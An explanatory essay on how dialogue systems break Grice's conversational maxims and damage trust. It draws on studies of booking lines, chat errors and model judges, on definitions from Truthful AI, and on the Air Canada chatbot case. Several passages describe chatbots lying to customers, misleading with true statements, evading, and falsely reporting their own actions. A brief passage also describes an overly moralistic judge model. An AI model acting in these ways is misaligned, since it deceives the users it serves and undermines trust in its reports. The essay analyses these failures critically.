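# Dishonest, evasive and irrelevant dialogue systems: how breaches of conversational cooperation damage trust

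## What do people assume about a partner in conversation?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a telephone booking line, a voice assistant or a chatbot. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) calls the newer ones conversational agents. People tend to interpret such a program's words as they would a person's, which requires both knowing the language and having some view of what the speaker is trying to do. In the best-known account of how people do this, the British philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners make sense of what speakers say by assuming that the speakers are cooperating.

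There are at least four ways a dialogue system can let down a user who makes this assumption. It can lie, avoid answering a question, correct the user too much, or ignore the purpose of the exchange. These are failures only because the user has expectations, so we should start with those expectations.

### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that people in conversation rarely trade unconnected remarks. They recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction. Someone may set the purpose at the start by asking a question, or it may develop as they talk, and in casual chat it may be very loose. Still, at every stage some remarks would be out of place. Grice's Cooperative Principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose or direction of the conversation requires at each stage.

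Grice's cooperative principle is very general, so he adds more specific maxims and sorts them into four categories, with names taken from Kant. Two of the categories each have a broad rule, or supermaxim, with narrower maxims under it.

| Category | Supermaxim | Maxims |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | | Give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require. Give no more than they require. |
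| Quality | Try to make your contribution true. | Do not say what you believe to be false. Do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. |
| Relation | | Be relevant. |
| Manner | Be perspicuous (clear). | Avoid obscure expressions. Avoid ambiguity. Be brief. Be orderly. |

Grice's maxims describe what a listener presumes about a speaker unless something suggests otherwise, although they read like commands or tips for good conversation. Grice thinks people presume much the same when nobody is talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a friend who is helping to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt. A cook mixing a cake does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later. People also expect a helper to make clear what he is doing and to do it promptly.

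Grice's first explanation of why people presume this much of each other, which he calls dull but adequate at a certain level, is that people do in fact behave this way. They learned to as children and it would take effort to stop, and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He wanted a fuller explanation, and for a time he thought of conversation as something like a contract, in which the parties share an immediate aim, fit their contributions to one another and understand that nobody simply walks off in the middle. But quarrels and letters fit this picture badly. In the end he hoped to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as giving and getting information, has reason to want talk that follows the maxims, though he admitted he was not sure he could.

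Some maxims matter more than others. A speaker who goes on too long is criticized less harshly than one who says something he believes to be false. Grice considered leaving the first maxim of Quality off the list, because the others apply only once a listener assumes it is satisfied, but he kept it for convenience. He also questioned whether the second maxim of Quantity, which warns against giving too much information, was needed. Extra information may only waste time, and where it misleads because the hearer looks for a point in it, the maxim of Relation may already cover the case. He acknowledged that the maxim of Relation, "Be relevant," raises hard questions about what kinds of relevance there are, how relevance shifts during a conversation, and how people legitimately change the subject, and he left these for later work.

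Grice words the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible. He acknowledges that this is too narrow, since people also talk to influence and direct one another. Other rules, such as "Be polite", also apply to conversation, but he treats them as separate from the conversational maxims.

### From words to implied meaning

The maxims are useful because they explain how people convey things they do not say. Grice's example is a driver, A, standing beside a car that obviously will not move. When B comes up to him, A says he is out of petrol, and B replies that there is a garage round the corner.

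Taken literally, B has reported the location of a building. A nevertheless comes away thinking that he can probably buy petrol there. Grice calls a meaning that a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. With his general pattern for working one out, A's reasoning goes like this:

1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that B has stopped observing the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle.
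3. The remark would be irrelevant to a stranded driver, and so would break the maxim of Relation, unless B thinks that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, or at least that this is possible.
4. B knows that A is able to work out step 3.
5. B has done nothing to stop A from thinking it. He has not added, for instance, that the place may be shut by now.
6. So B intends A to think that the garage is or may be open, with petrol for sale, or is at any rate willing to let him think so. That is the implicature.

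Hardly anyone works through these steps consciously. Grice requires only that a hearer who grasped the point at once could still justify it with this argument. The second step matters most, because without it A would know only that a stranger had mentioned a garage.

Because an implicature is not part of what the sentence means, the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as B would have done by adding the words he leaves out in step 5. For the same reason, the implicature can be false when the sentence is true.

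Service conversations are full of such inferences. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, give part of a telephone call in which a travel agent asks a client what day in May she wants to travel. The client replies that she has to be there for a meeting from the 12th to the 15th, which does not strictly answer the question. To infer that she wants to fly on the 11th, the agent has to assume that the meeting is relevant, that she must be there to attend it, and that people like to arrive the day before. Later schools have revised or replaced Grice's maxims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, but any theory of conversation has to account for cases like this one.

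### Common ground

To work out an implicature, a hearer needs more than the maxims. Grice also lists the conventional meaning of the words, the context and background knowledge. He adds that both parties must have all of these available, and must know or assume that they both do. A can work out what B's remark implies because A can see that B can see the car.

What meets this condition is usually called common ground. Both parties take it for granted, and both know that they do. Two people can have the same information without its being common ground. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them together, it would have been common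 ground between them.

It is hard to say exactly what the second case adds. The psychologist Herbert Clark illustrates the problem with Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon (Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*). Each must expect the meeting, believe that both expect it, believe that both believe that, and so on without end. Nobody could check such a list, since its first four levels alone contain 30 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a solution in 1969. Ken and Maggy need only a shared basis, in this case their spoken agreement. It is evident to both of them, and it indicates to each that they will meet and that the other has the same evidence. They can then infer the higher levels if they need them, without holding them all in mind.

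Some common ground is personal and comes from things people have done or talked about together. The rest comes from belonging to the same community, as when two dentists assume they have had similar training. People have to keep their common ground up to date as they talk, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the word. She asks, "Have a car?", and waits for his yes before answering that they do not. Small checks like this, along with nods and murmurs of "uh-huh", establish that each person has understood the other well enough for their purpose.

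### Four ways of failing a maxim

Speakers often fail to fulfil the maxims, usually without harm. Grice distinguishes four ways this happens, and the differences matter a good deal for trust.

A speaker may violate a maxim, which in Grice's narrow sense means breaking it quietly. Suppose B knows that the garage round the corner closed last year and the building is empty. Everything he tells the driver is true, but the driver still goes through the steps above, reaches the conclusion they support, and walks round the corner for nothing.

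A speaker may opt out of a maxim by saying or making it plain that he will not cooperate in the way it requires. Grice's example is someone who says that his lips are sealed. The listener learns only that there is something to know and that this speaker will not reveal it.

A speaker may be unable to satisfy one maxim without breaking another. Suppose A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A would like to visit a friend on the way. A asks where the friend lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less than A needs. The most likely explanation is that B could not be more specific without saying something he lacks evidence for, so A concludes that B does not know which town the friend lives in.

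A speaker may also flout a maxim, breaking it so openly that the listener will notice and look for a reason. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. He has not opted out, since he wrote the letter. He knows his own pupil's ability, and he knows that the reader wants more. He must therefore be implying that the pupil is no good at philosophy, which he would rather not write down. Irony works similarly, but the speaker openly breaks the maxim of Quality.

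Only a quiet violation of a maxim exploits the listener, because in the other cases the listener can tell that the ordinary presumption of cooperation has failed somewhere and can adjust. Someone who hears "my lips are sealed" can ask somebody else. A can see that B's answer about the friend falls short, and can buy a map or make a phone call. The reader of the reference notices what the letter leaves out and so gets the message. (Grice does say that a speaker who flouts a maxim "exploits" it, but he means that the speaker makes use of the maxim, and the listener loses nothing.) The driver can't tell that anything is wrong, and B needs him to go on presuming cooperation, because that presumption leads him from a true remark about the garage to the false belief that he can get petrol there.

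Many quiet violations are harmless. A speaker who rambles breaks the maxim of brevity but usually misleads nobody. A clash between maxims, however, is harmless only if the speaker breaks the right one. If B had been embarrassed at not knowing the town and had named one at random, he would have given the detail A wanted by violating Quality, and A would have had no way to tell.

The driver's complaint against B is different in kind from a complaint about a faulty fuel gauge, and philosophers describe the difference as one between trust and reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows Richard Holton in saying that to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts Katherine Hawley's definition of trusting someone as relying on them to meet a commitment that one believes they have.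 Someone who fails to meet that commitment can therefore leave us feeling betrayed, rather than merely disappointed as we would be by a broken alarm clock.

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), research on decisions people make with AI generally uses "trust" for a user's attitude and "reliance" for their behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting the system's advice. The two can differ, since a person may have to use a system they think poorly of.

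### From scripts to preference training

The earliest dialogue systems followed scripts. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and rearranging the user's own sentences, so that "You hate me" came back as a question about what made the user think so. When no keyword matched, it produced something like "Please go on". Jurafsky and Martin explain that Weizenbaum chose the role carefully, because a patient who hears a therapist say "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that she has never heard of a boat. Systems for practical tasks worked differently. GUS, a travel planner from 1977, used a frame, a form with slots for details such as the departure city, destination and date, and asked questions until it had filled them. Siri and Alexa long followed the same basic design. Most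 new systems use a large language model, a program that composes its reply piece by piece from statistical patterns in an enormous body of text, and voice assistants have been moving to such models too (*Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025)). The change has been so quick that the latest release of a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, puts frame-based systems in an online appendix.

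A language model fresh from its text is a poor partner in conversation, because its only training so far has been to predict the next word. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good answers, and then on preferences. Heintz (2026), in *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, describes the aim of preference training as getting the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. In its classic form the developer has the model produce two answers to the same request, and a rater, either a person or another program, picks the better one. After many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

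P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means about 73 per cent, and a gap of two means about 88. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and use the pairs of answers to adjust the language model directly.

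Dialogue systems are trained on human comparisons because many goals are easy for a person to judge but hard to write down as an exact rule, as Nathan Lambert puts it in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. His example is a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip and asked which was better. Almost anyone can make that choice, though few could write a formula for a good backflip. Good answers in conversation are also easier to judge than to define. But the comparisons record only which answer the rater chose, so truth, completeness and relevance affect training only as far as raters notice and care about them.

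## Which of Grice's principles does each failure break?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot, "Can I get a refund if I cancel tonight?" The true answer is yes, until midnight, for a $50 fee. The chatbot has access to her booking and the airline's rules, so it could tell her this. Here are five replies it might give instead.

| Failure | Reply | Maxims it breaks | What the customer wrongly infers |
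|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "No, your ticket is non-refundable." | Quality | Her money is gone whether she cancels or not. |
| Misleading truth | "Our cheapest tickets are non-refundable." (Hers is not one of them.) | Quantity (too little), Relation | Hers is one of the cheapest tickets, so her money is gone. |
| Evasion | "Refunds depend on the ticket type and the time of cancellation." | Quantity (too little) | The chatbot has no way of knowing which rule applies to her. |
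| Pedantic correction | "What we offer is a fare reimbursement, not a refund." | Relation, Quantity (too little about the money, too much about the word) | The difference matters, so she would get something less than cash, perhaps a voucher. |
| Seat upgrade | "You can move to a seat with extra legroom for 40 dollars." | Relation, Quantity (too little) | A refund is out of the question, and this is what the airline can do for her instead. |

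The last column assumes that she takes the chatbot to be cooperating, as the stranded driver took B to be.

The lie and the misleading truth break different maxims, but both leave her with the same false belief, and so she keeps a ticket she could have cashed in. Only the lie contradicts the airline's rules. She infers the false belief from the misleading truth, much as the driver inferred from the mention of a garage that it had petrol, because a remark about the cheapest tickets would be irrelevant unless hers was one of them. Software that checked each sentence against the rules would catch the lie but miss the misleading truth.

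Quantity appears in four of the five rows. Any reply that leaves a question unanswered gives less information than the user asked for, so we can infer little from a breach of Quantity about which failure has occurred. The same failure can also break different maxims. The chatbot could also evade the question by reciting six paragraphs of terms and conditions, which would break Manner, or by claiming that it can't see her booking, which would break Quality. *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) surveys 78 papers that apply the maxims to language technology, including one that treats a model's preference for "I don't know" over a more informative answer as a failure of Quantity. If the model does have the answer, "I don't know" is also false.

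The replies also differ in how easily the customer can detect the failure. After the correction or the seat upgrade, she can see that the chatbot hasn't answered her, and she may ask again. After the lie or the misleading truth, she has no reason to. The evasion is harder to classify. If she reasons as A did about the friend in the South of France, she will decide that the chatbot is vague because it lacks the information, and she may spend the rest of the evening on hold to the call centre while the deadline passes. If the chatbot had told her that it could not discuss refunds, it would have opted out openly, and she would have drawn no false conclusion about her ticket.

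The broken maxim might still predict how badly things go. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, work this out for tasks in which each partner knows something that the others need. On their definition, the listener can fully act on a message only if it meets two conditions. Everything in it must be true according to what the speaker knows, and at least some of it must be new. The listener must also be able to recover all of what the speaker needed to get across, which they express as a fraction that has to equal 1:

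(what the message conveys that the speaker knows to be true) / (everything the message conveys, plus everything the speaker knows that is not yet public)

The customer needs to know three facts: that a refund is available, the deadline and the fee. The full answer scores 3/3, while a bare "Yes" scores 1/3. An answer that breaks Quality or Relation fails the truth-and-novelty condition, so the listener has nothing correct to act on. Breaking Quantity or Manner only lowers the fraction, and the listener is predicted to be able to act but to get something wrong. For example, a customer who hears only "Yes" can cancel, but she may do it after the deadline.

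VanderHoeven and colleagues report that Grice's maxims predicted distinct kinds of failure in a simulated building game. Three language models each saw one side of a block structure and gave instructions to a fourth, which placed the blocks. The models found communicating hard even when they could all see every side. Working through instructions, they completed less than half of the structure in 20 turns. A single model that saw every side completed more than 90 per cent, though it also got a short list of correct moves at each step, which the group did not.

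The players were all machines, though, and the formula counts only what a message literally conveys. By that measure, the misleading truth scores well on the first condition because it is true and the customer didn't know it. It still misleads her as much as the lie would have, although by the formula it should do only the milder kind of damage.

### A telephone booking line

In the early 1990s, a group at Roskilde University in Denmark designed the dialogue for a telephone system that booked domestic flights. The system had a vocabulary of about 500 words and asked all the questions. A puzzled caller who asked a question back was likely to derail it, so the designers had a practical reason to make its turns cooperative. Dybkjær, Bernsen and Dybkjær's *Grice Incorporated* (1996) describes how they did this.

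The designers began with a simulation in which a person played the part of the system. Over seven rounds, 24 people took part in 125 conversations, which lasted about seven hours in total. The designers found 120 problems, treated each as a breach by the system of some principle of cooperation, and derived 14 principles from them. They compared this list with Grice's only afterwards, which makes the comparison a fairer test than if they had started from his maxims and looked for breaches.

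Four of the 14 turned out to be Grice's maxims in other words. The rule to keep the system's turns as short as possible, for instance, is his "Be brief". Three more were special cases of his maxims. The system should ask the same question in the same words every time, give feedback on each piece of information the caller provides, and spell out what the caller has committed to. The remaining seven had no counterpart in Grice at all, and the designers grouped them under three headings:

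- **Partner asymmetry.** A speaker who is not a normal conversational partner should make that known. The system should explain what it can and cannot do, and how to talk to it.
- **Background knowledge.** A speaker should take account of what the other person knows, and of what that person can fairly expect the speaker to know. One caller wanted a one-way ticket at a discount. Discounts applied only to return tickets, so the system never raised the subject, and at the end the frustrated caller asked whether the discount had gone through. Another was surprised that the system did not offer a waiting list for a full flight.
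- **Repair.** When the system fails to understand, it should make this plain and start to put it right.

Dybkjær and colleagues suggest that Grice missed these principles because typical human conversations lack the asymmetry, because background knowledge is so pervasive that it is easy to overlook, and because he was not studying breakdowns. The background-knowledge principles also help explain the refund case. The pedantic correction goes wrong largely because most customers use "refund" for any money they get back, and a cooperative partner would know that.

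None of the 14 principles matched either of Grice's two maxims of Quality. The designers explained that nobody sets out to build a booking system that gives customers false information, so truth never came up as a design problem. They added both maxims to the list. They then tested the system in 57 conversations with 12 new people, with only the speech recognition still simulated. The principles the system broke included the maxim against saying what is false.

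One exchange from this test is close to the refund question. A caller who had expressed interest in a discount asked for a flight at 7:20. The system replied that there was no departure at 7:20 and offered the nearest discounted one, at 10:50. There was a flight at 7:20, but at full price. *Principles for the Design of Cooperative Spoken Human-Machine Dialogue*, a companion paper by Bernsen, Dybkjær and Dybkjær from the same year, attributes this to a breach of Quantity, because the system withheld the full-price flight, and to a failure of repair, because the system should have asked whether the time or the discount mattered more. But "There is no departure at 7:20" is also false, unless the caller guesses that it covers only discounted flights. The caller could fairly have called it an untruth, although Bernsen and colleagues, who wrote the list, filed it under Quantity.

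The same test led the designers to reclassify some mistakes they had first counted as user errors. The system's introduction told callers to say "change" if they wanted to correct something. Many forgot and used whole sentences, as they would with a person, and the system usually failed to understand them. The designers decided that these were design faults, since many people cannot set aside their ordinary habits of speech just because a machine tells them to. They added a requirement that callers be able to do what the system asks of them.

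Two further principles about asking for clarification brought the final list to 24. Thirteen are general, including nine that are Grice's maxims, and 11 are specific applications. Almost all the problems in the user test fitted one of the principles, whether we use the count of 86 from Dybkjær and colleagues or the 119 in the companion paper. This is good evidence that the list covers the problems of a booking line, but weaker evidence that other people would sort them the same way, because the same researchers wrote the principles and did the sorting. They also had not used the list systematically when designing the system, so the test could not show whether following it prevents problems, as Bernsen and colleagues point out.

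### Errors in casual chat

Casual chat has a much looser purpose than booking a flight, so it is harder to say what cooperation requires. Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, applied the maxims to a Japanese system built for small talk. They collected 1,146 typed conversations between the system and 116 people. Annotators judged that about 40 per cent of the system's utterances made the conversation difficult, or at least not easy, to continue.

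The researchers sorted these errors by whether a reader could notice them from the utterance alone, by comparing it with the user's last message, from the wider context, or only with knowledge of the world or of manners. For errors in replies and errors in context, they created one type for each of Grice's four maxims. A system that responded to a question about its hobby by asking about the user's last trip breached Relation. A system that asked a user who was into video games, "Do you stay away from video games?" breached Quality. The researchers based other types on observation, for a total of 16.

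Three annotators then labelled each of 580 faulty utterances. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.40 (moderate) for the four broad levels but only 0.24 for the 16 types. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers merged all eight Grice-based types into a single "cooperativeness error", so much of the disagreement was about which maxim an utterance had broken. The most common confusion was between Quality and Relation in replies. Annotators chose Quality if they thought the system had failed to understand the user, and Relation if they saw a reply on the wrong subject.

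Higashinaka and colleagues offer two explanations. The system's replies may have been so uncooperative that no listener could work out an implied meaning, so the annotators had to guess. Or many replies may have broken several maxims at once, so the annotators had to pick one. The refund table gives the second explanation some support, since three of its five replies break two maxims each. The scheme itself may also be a cause. "Do you stay away from video games?" is a question, so it cannot be false, and counting it under Quality stretches that maxim to cover misunderstanding in general.

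A later study makes it unlikely that the single label was the main problem. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, let annotators attach as many labels as they liked, and agreement on the Grice-based scheme was still poor. They compared this scheme with two others on the same 599 utterances. One came from clustering more than 1,500 comments researchers had written about real errors. The other combined the Grice-based and clustering approaches into 17 error types.

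| Set of error types | Agreement between two experts (κ) | Agreement among ten crowd workers (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on Grice's maxims | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Based on comments about real errors | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Combined | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined scheme works better mainly because it gives annotators easier judgments to make. It separates errors of form from errors of content, on the grounds that chat systems often break the basic form of dialogue before any maxim becomes relevant. "Ignore question", for example, is an error of form. If a user asks "What do you eat?" and the system replies that it likes sports, an annotator only has to notice that the reply doesn't mention food. At least half of the crowd workers agreed on 507 of the 599 utterances when using the combined types, compared with 126 when using the Grice-based types.

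The combined scheme is reliable, but its labels can miss differences in how replies mislead. By its definitions, the last four replies in the refund table could all count as ignoring a question, because the customer asked for a yes or a no and none of them gives one. An annotator could apply that label quickly and consistently, but it would not explain why one customer gives up on her money, another expects a voucher and a third phones the call centre. The maxims do explain this, because they describe the reasoning that leads each customer to her conclusion. They seem to be more useful for explaining how a reply misleads than for classifying replies.

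The study also found that different kinds of system tend to make different errors. Two newer chatbots built on neural networks tended to give wrong information and contradict themselves. In one of them, these errors made up 30 and 27 per cent of the error labels respectively, while ignored questions made up about 1 per cent. In the three older systems, ignored questions accounted for roughly a fifth. However, more than half of one older system's labels were for wrong information, and the study sampled only ten conversations from each newer chatbot. Still, users are less likely to notice a wrong fact in an answer that stays on the subject than an answer about sports to a question about food.

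The maxims also overlap outside chat and machine dialogue. In *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, Schwellenbach links the common view that the maxims depend on one another to circular dependencies in how theorists have formulated them. Schwellenbach proposes a revised set.

### Maxims added for machines

Other researchers have kept Grice's four categories and added to them. Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, watched 23 people use the voice assistant Alexa in a laboratory at Amazon, where most of the authors worked. They marked over 700 possible breaches of the maxims in 2,279 exchanges. Breaches of Relation were by far the most common and drew the lowest ratings, while only seven were breaches of Quality.

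Some of the behavior that annoyed people broke none of Grice's four maxims. Alexa interrupted one participant after "set a timer for" to ask how long. Another participant asked about the weather and got an answer, followed by a tip about other things to try. Panfili and colleagues proposed covering these cases with a maxim of Priority, which says that humans take conversational priority over AI.

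Relation already covers the unwanted tip and the seat upgrade, where the chatbot replaced the customer's subject with another. The interruption is a better case for a new maxim, because "Timer for how long?" is a relevant question that came too early. Grice's general principle mentions the stage a conversation has reached, so it arguably covers bad timing even though no maxim does. But the principle binds both speakers equally, and the participants did not think of themselves as Alexa's equals. They objected when Alexa talked over them, though they talked over it freely. Panfili and colleagues present Priority as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Not everyone minded the tips, and the participant who complained about one attributed the complaint to being cranky.

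In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) rewrote Grice's maxims with language models in mind, as requirements on a response, and added Benevolence and Transparency. They intend the whole set to apply to both people and machines, though each will meet it in different ways.

| Added maxim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Priority | Humans take conversational priority over AI, for example in starting exchanges and holding the floor. |
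| Benevolence | 1. Do not be insensitive, rude or harmful. 2. Do not go along with harmful or unethical requests, or endorse them. |
| Transparency | 1. Recognise the limits of your knowledge, including your expertise, evidence, experience and grasp of the context. 2. Recognise what you can and cannot do. 3. Be open about any unwillingness to discuss a subject or to take relevant advice. |

Benevolence fits poorly with the other maxims, since Grice left politeness out of his. Its second requirement goes beyond politeness because it can require a system to withhold what the user's purpose calls for. If someone asks how to disable a stranger's car, a full, true, relevant and orderly answer would serve their purpose. Here Benevolence overrides the other maxims, and the system has to opt out of them.

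Transparency is more relevant to the refund case. Its second requirement is nearly the same as the Danish principle that a system should explain what it can and cannot do, which suggests that the need for it predates language models. Transparency also accounts for the evasion better than Quantity does. The main problem with the vague reply about ticket types is that the customer can't tell whether the chatbot is unable or unwilling to answer. A chatbot that openly declined to discuss refunds would give her just as little information about her ticket, but it would satisfy Transparency and she would know to ask elsewhere.

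Training can push a system towards false answers. Miehling and colleagues cite LaMDA, a Google language model that human raters often marked down for answering "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island. The answer was accurate because LaMDA has no favourite island, but a model trained on such ratings learns to name one.

Krause and Vossen mention another addition, a maxim of Trust, which one group used to evaluate teaching chatbots in German. The additions overlap with one another and with Grice's original maxims, so they are unlikely to make it easier to sort failures by maxim.

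### Models as judges

A language model can label conversations faster than people can if it is given the conversation, a maxim and an instruction to decide whether the response breaks that maxim. Miehling and colleagues tried this in 2024 with three openly available models, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mixtral. The models labelled 1,000 conversations from a dataset that Anthropic had released, and the researchers compared the results with 50 conversations that people had labelled by hand. They used 12 of their 13 requirements, leaving out honesty, the requirement that a response reflect what the speaker takes to be true, because it is hard to assess from outside.

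The models had trouble telling the maxims apart. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with the engine" of a car, and the assistant explained which ones and how. The larger Llama model had to decide only whether the response stayed on the subject. The response clearly did, but the model marked it as off topic, explaining that the user's intent might be harmful or illegal and that the assistant should not have helped. It had treated a breach of Benevolence as a breach of Relation. For every requirement, the model's labels were least accurate on responses it had marked as going along with a harmful request.

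Miehling and colleagues attributed this to training that had stressed harmlessness and left the models moralistic about everything. Those models are now several generations old and the experiment used only 50 hand-labelled conversations, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a current model would make the same mistake. The kind of mistake is still worth knowing about because the model confused two maxims that have little to do with each other, whereas the human annotators of chat errors had confused maxims that really do overlap.

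*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used model judges on a far larger scale. Three fairly small models, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, answered about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums connected with seven countries, producing about 1.1 million responses. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was also one of the three models being tested, then gave every response a yes or a no on each of Grice's four maxims, using separate instructions for each maxim.

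The responses did well on Quality but badly on Quantity, mostly because they were too wordy. Gemma followed the maxims best overall, and on Quality and Relation the models ranked in much the same order across most countries and subjects. How well a response followed the maxims was only weakly related to the other features the audit measured, such as whether it generalised about a group of people or was written as if by a member of the culture in question.

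How reliable this is depends on how accurate the judges are. Two people checked 150 of each judge's decisions and marked each one correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Decisions correct, first annotator | Decisions correct, second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

The annotators saw the judge's label before they decided, which probably made them more likely to accept it, but one of them still rejected almost half of the decisions about Relation. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the maxims, especially Relation, are rougher than their other findings. The yes-or-no format may be part of the problem. Krause and Vossen warn that such simplified versions of the maxims can miss how much they depend on context, and Relation probably depends on it most, because what is relevant varies with what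 a particular person needs at a particular moment.

The high score for Quality needs caution for a different reason. The judge's instructions quoted Grice's maxim against saying what one believes to be false, but the judge had to choose between ratings based on explanation. A response passed if it came with an explanation, and failed if it was guesswork or stated facts without explaining them. Pawar and colleagues make clear that they were not testing factual correctness. By this standard, the airline's chatbot could pass if it falsely told the customer that her ticket is non-refundable because her fare class loses its value on cancellation. It could fail if it told her, correctly but without explanation, that she had until midnight and would pay 50 dollars.

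## When is a system lying, and when is it only wrong?

In the refund example, "No, your ticket is non-refundable" was a lie because the chatbot had access to the customer's booking and the airline's rules. A chatbot could produce the same sentence for less sinister reasons, and the customer couldn't tell the difference. It could also mislead her without saying anything false, or say something false about its own work rather than her ticket.

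| Case | What the chatbot tells her | How the reply came about |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "Your ticket is non-refundable." | The airline changed the rule an hour ago, and the chatbot's database still holds the old one. |
| Negligent falsehood | "Your ticket is non-refundable." | The chatbot could have looked up her booking but stated the rule for most tickets instead. |
| Lie | "Your ticket is non-refundable." | The chatbot found that she can have her money back, and denied it because the airline had told it to keep refunds down. |
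| Misleading truth | "Our cheapest tickets are non-refundable." | The chatbot found that she can have her money back, and made a true remark about other people's tickets. |
| False report of its own actions | "I've cancelled your ticket and sent the refund." | The chatbot has done neither. |

A false report of this kind may be an honest error, for instance if the booking system wrongly confirmed the cancellation. It gets its own row because the customer usually has only the chatbot's report to rely on. She can read the fare rules herself, but she can't watch the chatbot cancel a ticket, and once she thinks the ticket is cancelled, she stops trying to cancel it.

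### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate what a system says, what it believes and what is the case. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

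A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not make a system truthful, since the chatbot with the outdated database is honest but says something false. If the new rule did rule out refunds and the airline had also told the chatbot to deny them, the chatbot could be dishonest but truthful, because it would be denying a refund that it wrongly believed the customer could have.

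No useful system is always right, so Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and, above all, avoids negligent ones. A negligent falsehood is a statement that the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a statement counts depends on the information the system had, what current AI can work out about the subject, and the standards of the field. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter. A rule against negligent falsehoods therefore covers both the lie in the table and careless answers, but not honest errors.

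A human lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems, so they define an AI lie without them, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. To apply this definition, we would ask what the system would have said in slightly different circumstances. If the airline's chatbot denies refunds whenever a refund would be expensive, whatever the rules are, then its denials depend on the airline's interest rather than the facts. A developer could produce this behaviour by accident, by rewarding a system only for sales.

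Evans and colleagues had several reasons for preferring truthfulness to honesty as a public standard. An inspector can check a statement against the facts, but there is no general method for reading the beliefs of an arbitrary system, and a developer who wanted a system to be free to lie could make it hard to interpret. Responsibility can also be spread across a group. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false. We might then say that the company has lied although she has not, and a network of programs could do the same thing. Finally, a system that gains by saying something false, but loses by contradicting its beliefs, has an incentive to acquire the false belief, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion.

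This standard allows the misleading remark about the cheapest tickets, because the remark is true. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid misleading people with true statements too, but they think that requirement is too vague to enforce. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading. The customer is unlikely to ask this, but another program could ask for her.

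### The Air Canada case

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in Moffatt's favour and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

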